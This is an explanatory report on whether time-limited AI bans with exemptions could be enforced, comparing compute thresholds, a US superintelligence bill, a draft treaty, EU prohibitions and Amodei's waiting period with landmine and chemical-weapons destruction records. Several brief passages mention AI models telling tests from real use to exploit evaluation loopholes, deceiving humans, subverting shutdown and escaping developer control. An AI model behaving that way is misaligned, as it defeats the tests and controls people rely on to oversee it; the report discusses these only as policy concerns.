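# Can time-limited bans with exemptions on dangerous AI capabilities be enforced?

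## What is a time-limited ban with exemptions?

A time-limited ban with exemptions is a rule that prohibits something for a set period, requires anyone who already has it to get rid of it by a certain date, and exempts some uses or users. Most of these features are familiar from weapons treaties, though not always all of them together. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It sets a deadline for destroying stockpiles and lets members keep some mines for training in mine clearance, but the ban has no end date. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have since proposed rules for artificial intelligence (AI) with some of the same features. One of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, reached the US Congress in September 2026 but is unlikely to pass, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils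 bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

### The parts of a ban

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that applies them, and the technical means of checking and enforcing compliance. The rules can be divided further, and a ban can fail at any of these parts.

A ban has to define the thing it prohibits. The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode when a person comes near it or touches it. A ban also has to specify which acts are prohibited, usually making, possessing, using and transferring the thing. It need not cover all of these acts. If it covers only use, owners can keep their stockpiles and quickly start using them again. Whoever made the thing early keeps an advantage if the ban covers only production.

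Once a ban prohibits possession, existing owners must destroy what they have. The ban needs to set a deadline for this and define "destroyed". In practice, each owner also needs to declare what they had at the start, because nobody can confirm that a stock is gone without knowing how big it was.

An exemption is a use, a user or a quantity that the ban allows. Items that owners lawfully keep under an exemption are called retained stock. Exemptions complicate the inspector's job. If no items are permitted, any item an inspector finds is a violation, but if forty are permitted, the inspector has to work out whether the item is one of them.

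Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the rules. Enforcement combines verification with consequences for violations. A company or a person may face fines, closure or prison. For states, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes measures that start with sanctions and visa bans and go as far as disrupting the offender's AI project.

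### Two time limits

A time-limited ban with exemptions has two dates that are easy to confuse. The destruction deadline is the date by which existing banned items must be destroyed. After it, holding one without an exemption is a violation. The expiry date is when the ban itself lapses unless the parties renew it. Once the ban lapses, holding the item is no longer a violation.

A ban can have a deadline for destruction or an end date without having both. The Mine Ban Treaty gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile, counted from the day the treaty binds that member, and has unlimited duration. The 2023 open letter on AI, as quoted in a draft bill on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), called for a pause of at least six months in training any systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The quoted passage contains no duty to destroy anything.

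A ban can also end when a condition is met. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. With a condition, the drafters don't have to guess how many years the ban should last, but somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met. Whoever decides will be under pressure both to lift the ban and to keep it.

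### Models, weights and chips

Most of the vocabulary here follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It contains layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that represent these strengths are called weights, and a leading model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. The weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Copying this file costs almost nothing compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to acquire the resources to develop a leading system from scratch.

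Training is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. Its first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers, and fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a narrower task. Inference is running the model to get answers or actions, without changing the weights.

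The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Training runs use specialised chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). A training-capable chip can train large models efficiently, while an inference-only chip would run models but be too slow to be useful for training them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists inference-only chips among the hardware that engineers still have to develop. Such a chip's limit on training is an example of a self-limiting mechanism, a feature that restricts or ends the function of a device or model without an inspector.

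A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and its developer cannot recall it after release. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Nobody claims to have a settled legal test for superintelligence, and drafters define it in different ways.

The prohibited acts of making, holding and using correspond fairly directly to training a model, storing its weights and running inference. Barnett and colleagues treat the powers to restrict training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that a government may or may not have. Which one it needs depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. If one does, a limit on training comes too late for that model, and the government has to control who runs it.

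### Why a capability is harder to ban than an object

People who propose these bans usually worry about what a system can do, such as find and exploit software flaws, help design a pathogen, or carry out AI research unaided, rather than about a particular file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". This dependence on conditions causes much of the difficulty in enforcing a ban.

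An inspector can recognise a mine by sight, but nobody can yet tell what skills an AI model has by examining its weights. Testers have to set the model tasks instead, and they may miss a skill it has. Some skills emerge during training that nobody predicted, even with full knowledge of the set-up. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release are a poor guide to performance in real use. The tests may be out of date or too narrow, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. These faults mostly make models look more useful than they are. For a ban, underestimating a model's abilities is the greater worry. The report finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

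A model's capabilities can also change after someone has measured them. Developers get better results from the same weights by letting the model compute for longer before it answers, which they call inference-time scaling. They also add software, known as scaffolding, that lets the model plan and use tools. A test that finds a model harmless therefore covers only the model with the software used in the test.

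Capabilities also come in degrees. In one competition that the report describes, an AI agent (a model set up to act on its own with tools) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A legislator who wants to prohibit "dangerous" hacking ability has to choose a threshold, such as 50% or 77%, and specify the software, the number of attempts and the computing budget, since each changes the score. A single scale for overall capability is also awkward because current systems are what the report calls "jagged". They do well on some hard problems but fail at counting the objects in a picture.

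The same skill can be used for good or harm. A system that writes working code can help write malware, and repairing a flaw starts with finding it, as does exploiting it. Banning the skill prevents its use for repairs as well as attacks, while exempting repairs means that systems with the skill will still exist.

Because of these difficulties, drafters often prohibit an input instead. A compute threshold, as Koopmanschap and Barten use the term, is a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. Its great advantage is that a developer can calculate beforehand how much computation it will use. Barnett and colleagues graded the technical readiness of several dozen measures. They see no technological hurdle to defining compute thresholds, but think capability thresholds still need significant effort before anyone can apply them. These judgements are preliminary and come from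 researchers who favour a halt, but it seems hard to argue that capability thresholds are the readier of the two.

A compute threshold is imperfect because FLOP is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces such capabilities, so they set their own limit low. They also point out that a training run of a given size yields a more capable model each year as algorithms and data improve. A fixed limit therefore permits more capable models over time. Distillation, the training of a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the limit because it can pass on some of the larger model's skill with a fraction of the computation.

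### The example ban

The following ban is a hypothetical example with terms specific enough to use in calculations. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. For five years, nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP.
2. Models that an annex names leave service within 90 days.
3. The holders of those models destroy the weights within twelve months.
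4. Safety researchers may work on retained copies at declared sites, under a quota.

The destruction deadline is at twelve months, and the ban expires at five years. For about nine months, from day 90 to the end of the first year, nobody may offer the named models as a service, but storing the weights is still lawful. For the four years after that, the only lawful copies are the retained stock.

The first of the four lines uses an input and the other three use a list of names, so none prohibits a capability directly. The drafters therefore don't have to define the capability, but the lines leave out any equally dangerous model that is smaller and not in the annex.

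The example ban's limit of 10^26 FLOP would stop frontier developers from going further but affect almost no one else. The largest training runs probably passed that figure in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so the ban would permit a run 25 times as large. Their draft would prohibit new runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit a hundred times lower than the example ban's.

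If one AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, an assumed round figure, reaching the limit of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. A developer would reach it in 29 days with 100,000 such chips, or in a little over nine months with 10,000. A developer with fewer than about 1,600 could run them continuously for all five years and stay under the limit. Faster chips would reduce these times and the 1,600-chip threshold in proportion.

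Training covers any computation that changes the weights, so post-training counts towards the compute total. A developer who uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 for post-training has broken the ban, even though neither stage exceeds the limit alone. Inference does not count, however much the developer runs.

The text leaves the size of the quota, the inspections and the penalties blank. "Enforceable" has to mean that someone could fill in those blanks in a way that makes the ban work.

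### What "enforceable" means

In this report, a ban is enforceable if other parties detect the violations that matter in time to respond, and if violators can expect to lose more than they gain.

The phrase "violations that matter" is needed because no ban catches every violation. A company that exceeds the limit of 10^26 FLOP by one per cent breaks the rule but makes hardly anyone less safe. Training a model at ten times the limit, or secretly keeping and using a copy of an annex model, defeats the purpose of the ban.

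To be "in time", detection and response together have to take less than the breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the ban would need to reach the banned capability. In the example, an owner of 100,000 chips needs 29 days to reach the limit and 290 days to reach ten times the limit. An inspector who visits every three months could easily miss the 29-day effort but would have about three chances to catch the 290-day one. Retained weights are a harder case, because someone at a declared site who copies them out has a working model as soon as suitable chips are available. Safeguards there have to prevent the copying, since detecting it afterwards may be too late.

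The cost condition fits in one line. If *p* is the probability that others detect the violation and act on it, *L* the loss they then impose, and *G* what the violator stands to gain, deterrence requires

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If a company expects to gain $10 billion from a forbidden run and puts its chance of being caught at one in four, the penalty has to exceed $40 billion. At one in twenty it has to exceed $200 billion, which may be more than the company is worth and therefore more than any court can take. (The formula slightly overstates the penalty needed, since a violator who is stopped early also loses some of the gain.) For governments, neither side of the inequality is measured in dollars, and deterrence depends on what their leaders believe about *p*, *L* and *G*, whether or not they are right. A government convinced that the banned system would put it beyond anyone's reach has little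 reason to fear a later penalty, so only the first condition is useful against it.

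## Which AI bans of this kind exist or have been proposed?

None of the best-known AI bans has all the features of the example ban. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require the destruction of some systems, but its central prohibition is permanent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training, leaves existing models in use and has no fixed end date. The European Union (EU) has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025, also without an end date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a time-limited restriction, but it lasts 60 to 90 days and covers only one use of each new model.

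### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. It would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to administer the ban and the pause.

According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also outlaws any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. This provision may matter more in practice. The bill lists six such characteristics, and any one of them makes a system illegal. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by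 Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and "deploy" covers use inside the company that made it.

Superintelligence is still theoretical, so a duty to destroy it would not apply to any existing system when the bill became law, but the ban on precursors could apply to models that companies already run. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The department could also order a system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Some of these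 orders are much easier to undo than others. An owner can reconnect a model in minutes but needs another training run to replace deleted weights.

The summary gives no deadline for destruction, and neither does the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A bill without a deadline can be harsher than one with a deadline, because if possession is illegal and owners get no grace period, everyone who holds a model with a listed trait breaks the law on the first day. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty, by comparison, have four years to get rid of their mines.

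The two documents name no exemptions either, and the department would probably need some. Testing whether a model can hack into computers requires possessing and running it, so a tester who finds that it can has already been in possession of a banned system.

The American government has already forced models out of service, though under export controls rather than an AI ban. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic said that these controls led it to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. This suggests that a government can take a model offline quickly when one company serves it to everyone. It is little evidence of whether a government could make a company destroy a model's weights, since the quick return suggests that Anthropic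 kept them.

The pause on advanced AI lasts until the department is running, has written rules, and has set up a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would submit plans before they start work and get approval before public deployment. The executive branch would therefore largely control the length of the pause. A president could end it early by opening the department and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by taking years to write them. Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported, so an early end seems more likely than a prolonged pause while he is in office.

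Individuals who break the rules face up to 20 years in prison. Reason points out that this covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so a developer that saw signs of a banned skill in its own tests could be liable without being sure that the model had it. Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Tom's Guide describes as losing authorisation to operate. They could also forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation.

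The bill can only bind people American courts can reach. It instructs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders told Cappelletti that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against self-improving AI, which he thinks could win some Republican support.

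### A draft treaty that limits training

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. No government has adopted the treaty.

The draft limits new training runs to 10^24 FLOP and post-training to 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP remain lawful if developers declare them and accept monitoring. Anyone who owns a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips from 2022) must move it to a monitored site.

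Under the limit on clusters, someone whose cluster is just small enough to escape monitoring could carry out an undeclared run within weeks, but would need years to finish a prohibited one. At the speed assumed for the example ban, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 16 chips take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24. The post-training limit has less of a margin. The same 16 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months, so their owner could take an open-weight model and break the rule within a year. Faster chips don't change this much, because the draft counts clusters in H100-equivalents.

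The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, so it needs no deadline for destroying weights. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the draft allows for a new training run, so it would be illegal to train that model again, but anyone with a copy could keep running it. This is a sensible tradeoff if the danger comes from models nobody has built yet, because the coalition would not have to hunt for copies of old ones.

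The draft also prohibits some research, because better algorithms would let a lawful training run produce a more dangerous model. The research ban seems to me by far the hardest part to check, because a large training run needs buildings, chips and electricity, whereas an algorithmic discovery may need only a few people and a modest computer. The draft therefore relies on legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification aimed at researchers as well as chips.

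The treaty would last until AI development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe, though people dispute how it would actually end.

### The EU's prohibited practices

The EU's AI Act (2024) is the only one of the four texts that is law. Its Article 5 originally prohibited eight practices. One is social scoring, or rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Others include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile, and inferring employees' emotions at work. It also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. A 2026 amendment adds prohibitions targeting AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

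For most of these practices, the law prohibits selling, putting into service or using a system for that purpose, but not training or storing a model. A company that had built a social-scoring system had to stop offering and using it by 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force, but could keep the weights. Existing systems got no permanent exemption from Article 5. An authority that later finds a prohibited system on the market can order the company to withdraw it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days.

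The EU therefore doesn't require anything to be destroyed, and compliance is fairly simple to verify. An employer who monitors the emotions of staff through their webcams probably has a supplier, a contract and employees who object. An inspector can work from these without establishing everything the underlying model can do. But Article 5 does not address models that are dangerous to possess, so it would be of little use to a government worried about an AI-designed pathogen. The Act also excludes systems built solely for scientific research and those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

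The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €7 billion. If the company has a one in four chance of being caught, that fine deters only violations worth less than €1.75 billion to it. This is probably enough to deter workplace emotion recognition, which can't be worth much to a company, but it may not deter a developer that thinks its model will dominate the industry.

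The rules on fines took effect on 2 August 2025, six months after the prohibitions, so a company could break Article 5 in that period without risking a fine under the Act. Member states had until the same month to appoint the national authorities that enforce the prohibitions, and some missed the deadline. Article 5 has no expiry date, but the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of prohibited practices.

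### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei published his outline on 30 November 2026 as a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay arguing for slower AI progress. It proposes five rules, as described in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report:

1. Companies assess the risks of a model before they release it, and also when they train it or use it internally.
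2. Government agencies or licensed third parties carry out compulsory tests.
3. Outside evaluators work within the companies, with the kind of access that employees have.
4. A more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before the company uses it to improve future models.
5. The government can block training or deployment if a model passes certain capability thresholds and safeguards have not kept up.

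The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would give people time to study a new model before that model works on the next one, and a qualified agency could extend it.

The comparison is quite good, since the wait has a greater effect when progress is faster. If each generation of models takes six months to build and depends on help from the one before, a wait of two or three months stretches the cycle to eight or nine months, which slows progress by 25 to 33%. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would stretch it to three or four, slowing progress by 67 to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

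Checking compliance means distinguishing research on future models from everything else a company does. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. Some of that code presumably runs the company's website, some trains models, and a lot must fall in between, like a tool that makes every engineer faster. Evaluators with employees' access could read the code and the model's records of its work, but they would still need a rule for whether such a tool counts as research on future models.

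Anthropic has a similar rule of its own, with a 14-day wait. Freedom Bunker describes the rule as already in force, with an exemption for safety work, while InfoCom reports it as a plan. The wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to consider. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

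He nonetheless rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. His speed limit depends on that lead, but if a waiting period delays the Americans by two or three months per generation and Chinese developers don't slow down, the lead will be gone after two to six generations. This helps to explain why he also wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access to data centres.

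Casar answered that slowing down is insufficient and that Congress has to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had thought a lot about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thought that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. His objection about officials would apply more strongly to Casar's bill, whose department would have much wider powers.

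An earlier draft bill from Anthropic gave officials much less power. According to The News International, the government could block a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The threat had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to block a model, and no other official could suspend one. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws, while Amodei's outline lets states go further than the federal minimum.

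### The four texts compared

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited thing | Superintelligence; systems with a precursor trait; advanced development during the pause | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 FLOP; some research | Listed practices, such as social scoring | Using a new model to build its successor during the wait; advancing past thresholds without adequate safeguards |
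| Destruction | Supervised destruction of superintelligence; removal of dangerous capabilities | None for existing models | None; withdrawal from the market | None proposed |
| Deadline | None in the sponsors' summary | None for existing models | Original practices had to stop by 2 February 2025 | None for destruction |
| Exemptions | None in the sponsors' summary | Existing models and smaller runs stay lawful | Scientific research, military and national security, some police use | Other uses during the wait; Anthropic's own rule exempts safety work |
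| Verifier | New federal department | International body | National authorities | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorisation; forfeiture | From sanctions to disruption of the offender's AI project | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Blocked training or deployment; ordinary liability continues |
| Expiry | Ban permanent; pause ends once rules are in place | When AI development is safe | None | 60 to 90 days for each model, extendable |

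Most of these drafters avoid fixed dates, as do some others, including Senator Sanders. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, does include a fixed term. Its testing programme would last seven years, close to the five years of the example ban, but it involves no destruction. The bill would prohibit anyone who fails to meet its requirements, which include giving the government information about the system, from deploying an advanced AI system. Violators would be fined at least $1 million per day.

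With conditions, these drafters don't have to guess how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, but it is harder for a company to decide whether to keep its staff and chips idle or use them for something else.

### Definitions that leave a regulator without a test

The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many different kinds of work. A regulator couldn't apply this as it stands, because it doesn't specify which people to compare the AI with, which tasks to include or how many the AI has to pass. Suppose a model does better than the average adult on 80 out of 100 tasks, but better than the leading specialist on only ten. The model would seem superintelligent if the standard were the average adult, but would fall far short if it were the leading specialist.

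The summary also covers systems that someone can "easily" modify to reach this level. This is sensible because extra software and fine-tuning can improve a model considerably, but the regulator then has to test versions that don't exist yet and decide how much work counts as easy.

The sponsors' September release has a narrower definition, in which the AI "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", so a model that only equals people no longer qualifies. "Most" creates a new problem, because a regulator can't tell whether a model is ahead in more than half of all domains without a list of them. The result would change if that list split mathematics into ten fields and treated law as one.

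Under the release, AI also counts as superintelligence if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". Nobody can test this directly, so testers would have to infer it from lesser skills, such as hacking and deception. There is no agreed combination of these skills that amounts to the ability to overthrow a government.

Laws often state a broad standard and leave an agency to work out the details, and the proposed department would have scientific advisers to help it write tests. Those tests would need to exist before anyone could safely bring a prosecution, because people could face 20 years in prison under the bill, and American courts expect criminal laws to give fair warning of what is illegal.

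The same problem is more urgent for the ban on precursors, because models may already have the abilities it covers. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, but Reason found that the term appears only once in the bill and is not defined there. The bill instead prohibits the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. It is unclear whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

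Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, bases its main argument on the sponsors' announcement that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true in the bill's sense, the leading developers would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. According to Tom's Guide, the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both may be right, since a basic chatbot can lack all six traits while the strongest models have several. The sponsors might welcome a ban on those models, but they have presented the bill mostly as a way to stop something that doesn't exist yet.

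Amodei's waiting period is easy to time, but it is hard to know which models trigger it. InfoCom describes the rule as applying to models with increased capabilities, while Anthropic's own version applies to models that advance the frontier. A developer could release a series of small improvements and claim that none was a real advance. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. An agency would have to decide whether each needed its own wait of 60 to 90 days or whether all four were versions of one model.

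## Have states destroyed banned weapons by the deadline?

None of the AI laws and proposals above has yet made anyone destroy a model by a set date, so the evidence on destruction deadlines has to come from weapons treaties. The Mine Ban Treaty gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile and relies mostly on governments' own reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, gave owners ten years and required inspectors to watch the destruction. Members of the two treaties have destroyed most of what they declared, but some of the largest owners finished years late, and two members still have stockpiled mines. Several governments also had weapons they never declared, which inspectors at the destruction plants could not see.

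### Four years to destroy the mines

A new member of the Mine Ban Treaty must report its stock of mines within six months, and again every year by 30 April. The treaty has no inspectorate. In a review of its first twenty years, Human Rights Watch explthe negotiators' choice to put a clear prohibition ahead of complex verification: most of them expected the political consequences of a breach to deter governments. A small unit in Geneva supports the members, and those that are late come under pressure at regular meetings. Campaigners check the official reports against their own research and publish the results in an annual survey, Landmine Monitor. The treaty also has a formal procedure for suspected violations, but nobody used it in those twenty years.

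States that intended to join the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 12 million mines by the time it took effect in March 1999. Every member that faced the first deadline, 1 March 2003, met it. The total reached 37.3 million mines in 2004, 44 million in 2009 and more than 55 million in 2019, by which time 92 states had finished. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) gives the number of states as 94 and the total as still "over 55 million". Sri Lanka was the last to finish, in October 2021, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. A few states were days or months late, and only four missed their deadlines by years: Belarus, Greece, Turkey and Ukraine.

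Most mines were easy to destroy, since soldiers could burn them or blow them up in the open. Japan paid three companies $17.8 million to destroy a million mines, about $18 each. Chile destroyed its 299,219 mines two and a half years early and invited campaigners and journalists to watch.

Human Rights Watch thinks members would have been unlikely to comply so well without a deadline. It co-founded the campaign for the treaty and helps edit Landmine Monitor, so it isn't neutral, but members' rush to finish before March 2003 supports its view. A more serious problem with the evidence is that members chose to join, and the United States, Russia and China never did. The figures therefore mostly cover governments that had already decided they could manage without mines.

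### Ten years, with inspectors watching

The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter. A new member has 30 days to declare the type, amount and location of its chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency that implements the convention, then compare the stock with the declaration. They stay at a destruction plant while it is operating, and use cameras, samples and the plant's records to check that the declared weapons go in and nothing usable comes out. The state that owns the weapons pays for both the plant and the inspectors.

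The convention also defines destruction as converting the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into something unsuitable for weapons, and it bans dumping them at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits. These rules exclude the cheapest methods, including the one that most armies used for their mines.

States that owned banned weapons had to destroy the most dangerous ones in stages: 1% within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all within ten, by April 2007. Other members could extend the deadline by up to five years, to 29 April 2012 at the latest.

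Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States almost 28,000, together around 94% of the total. By the final deadline, the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia a little over 60%, so roughly a quarter of the declared tonnage remained. Russia finished on 27 September 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023. The other members had agreed in December 2011 to let late owners continue destroying their stocks after the deadline, with extra reporting, and imposed no penalty.

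The inspectors couldn't make either country work faster, but the staged deadlines gave everyone plenty of warning about delays. Russia missed the 1% target in 2000, twelve years before the final deadline. The Mine Ban Treaty has no such stages, and Greece did not start destroying its mines until almost eight months after its four-year deadline. The example ban also has a single destruction deadline, at twelve months. Its drafters could require holders to declare every copy of an annex model by an earlier date, perhaps in the third month.

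### Why some owners were late

| Owner | Weapons | Final deadline | Finished | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Mines | 1 March 2008 | April 2017 | Toxic liquid explosive |
| Greece | Mines | 1 March 2008 | Not finished | Late start, contracts, an explosion, environmental rules |
| Turkey | Mines | 1 March 2008 | June 2011 | Mines containing depleted uranium |
| Ukraine | Mines | 1 June 2010 | Not finished | Toxic liquid explosive, then war |
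| Russia | Chemical weapons | 29 April 2012 | 27 September 2017 | Lack of money, late start |
| United States | Chemical weapons | 29 April 2012 | 7 July 2023 | Local opposition to incinerators, new technology |

Belarus and Ukraine inherited millions of Soviet PFM mines, small plastic devices that aircraft and rockets scatter. The mines contain a toxic liquid explosive, so soldiers can't simply blow them up in a field. Destroying them requires a plant with sophisticated pollution controls. Belarus finished nine years after the treaty's deadline, but it destroyed all 3.4 million of its PFM mines.

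Ukraine had destroyed about half its stock when Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 stopped the work. It reported 3,364,433 mines remaining at the start of 2024, nearly all of them PFMs, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Preliminary Observations on Stockpile Destruction and the Retention of Anti-Personnel Mines* (2024). That number is uncertain because Ukraine cannot count mines in depots that Russia has occupied or bombed. The government says it will destroy the rest once the fighting ends and it has recovered its territory. In July 2025 it declared the whole treaty suspended, but ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) argues that the treaty does not allow suspension.

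Russian forces have dropped PFM mines from drones. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on stockpile destruction and mines retained to the mine ban treaty* (2025), nobody can tell whether these came from Russia's own stock or from captured Ukrainian depots. Missing a destruction deadline can therefore allow a state that never accepted the ban to capture the weapons.

Greece's delays came more from problems with contractors than from the mines themselves. It shipped part of its stock of about 1.5 million mines to Bulgaria, where legal and contractual disputes held up the work for years. In October 2014 explosions demolished the Bulgarian plant and killed 15 workers. Greece then promised to finish by the end of 2019, but problems with environmental rules stopped the work again. A revised contract moved the work to Croatia and allowed 18 months. In 2023 the Croatian company destroyed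 8,475 mines, leaving 334,938. At that pace, destroying the rest would take about forty more years. Greece also complained that the Croatian authorities had not countersigned the company's certificate for most of these mines, so even a cooperative state could not easily document what had happened.

The president of the treaty's 2024 review conference accepted that Greece had always meant to comply and that circumstances beyond its control had caused the delay. This seems generous, since Greece did not start the work until after the deadline. The work stopped again in 2025 and then resumed. At a members' meeting in December, the ICBL said Greece still could not say when it would finish. The ICBL put the number of mines remaining in Greece and Ukraine at 3.6 million.

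Russia and the United States, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, finished destroying them late for different reasons. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and depended partly on foreign donors, including the United States, to build its plants. The first opened in December 2002, more than five years after the convention took effect. The United States had the money and spent roughly $40 billion, more than $1 million a tonne. But people living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado objected to incinerators, and Congress made the army look for other methods. The Kentucky plant began destroying weapons in 2019, seven years after the final deadline.

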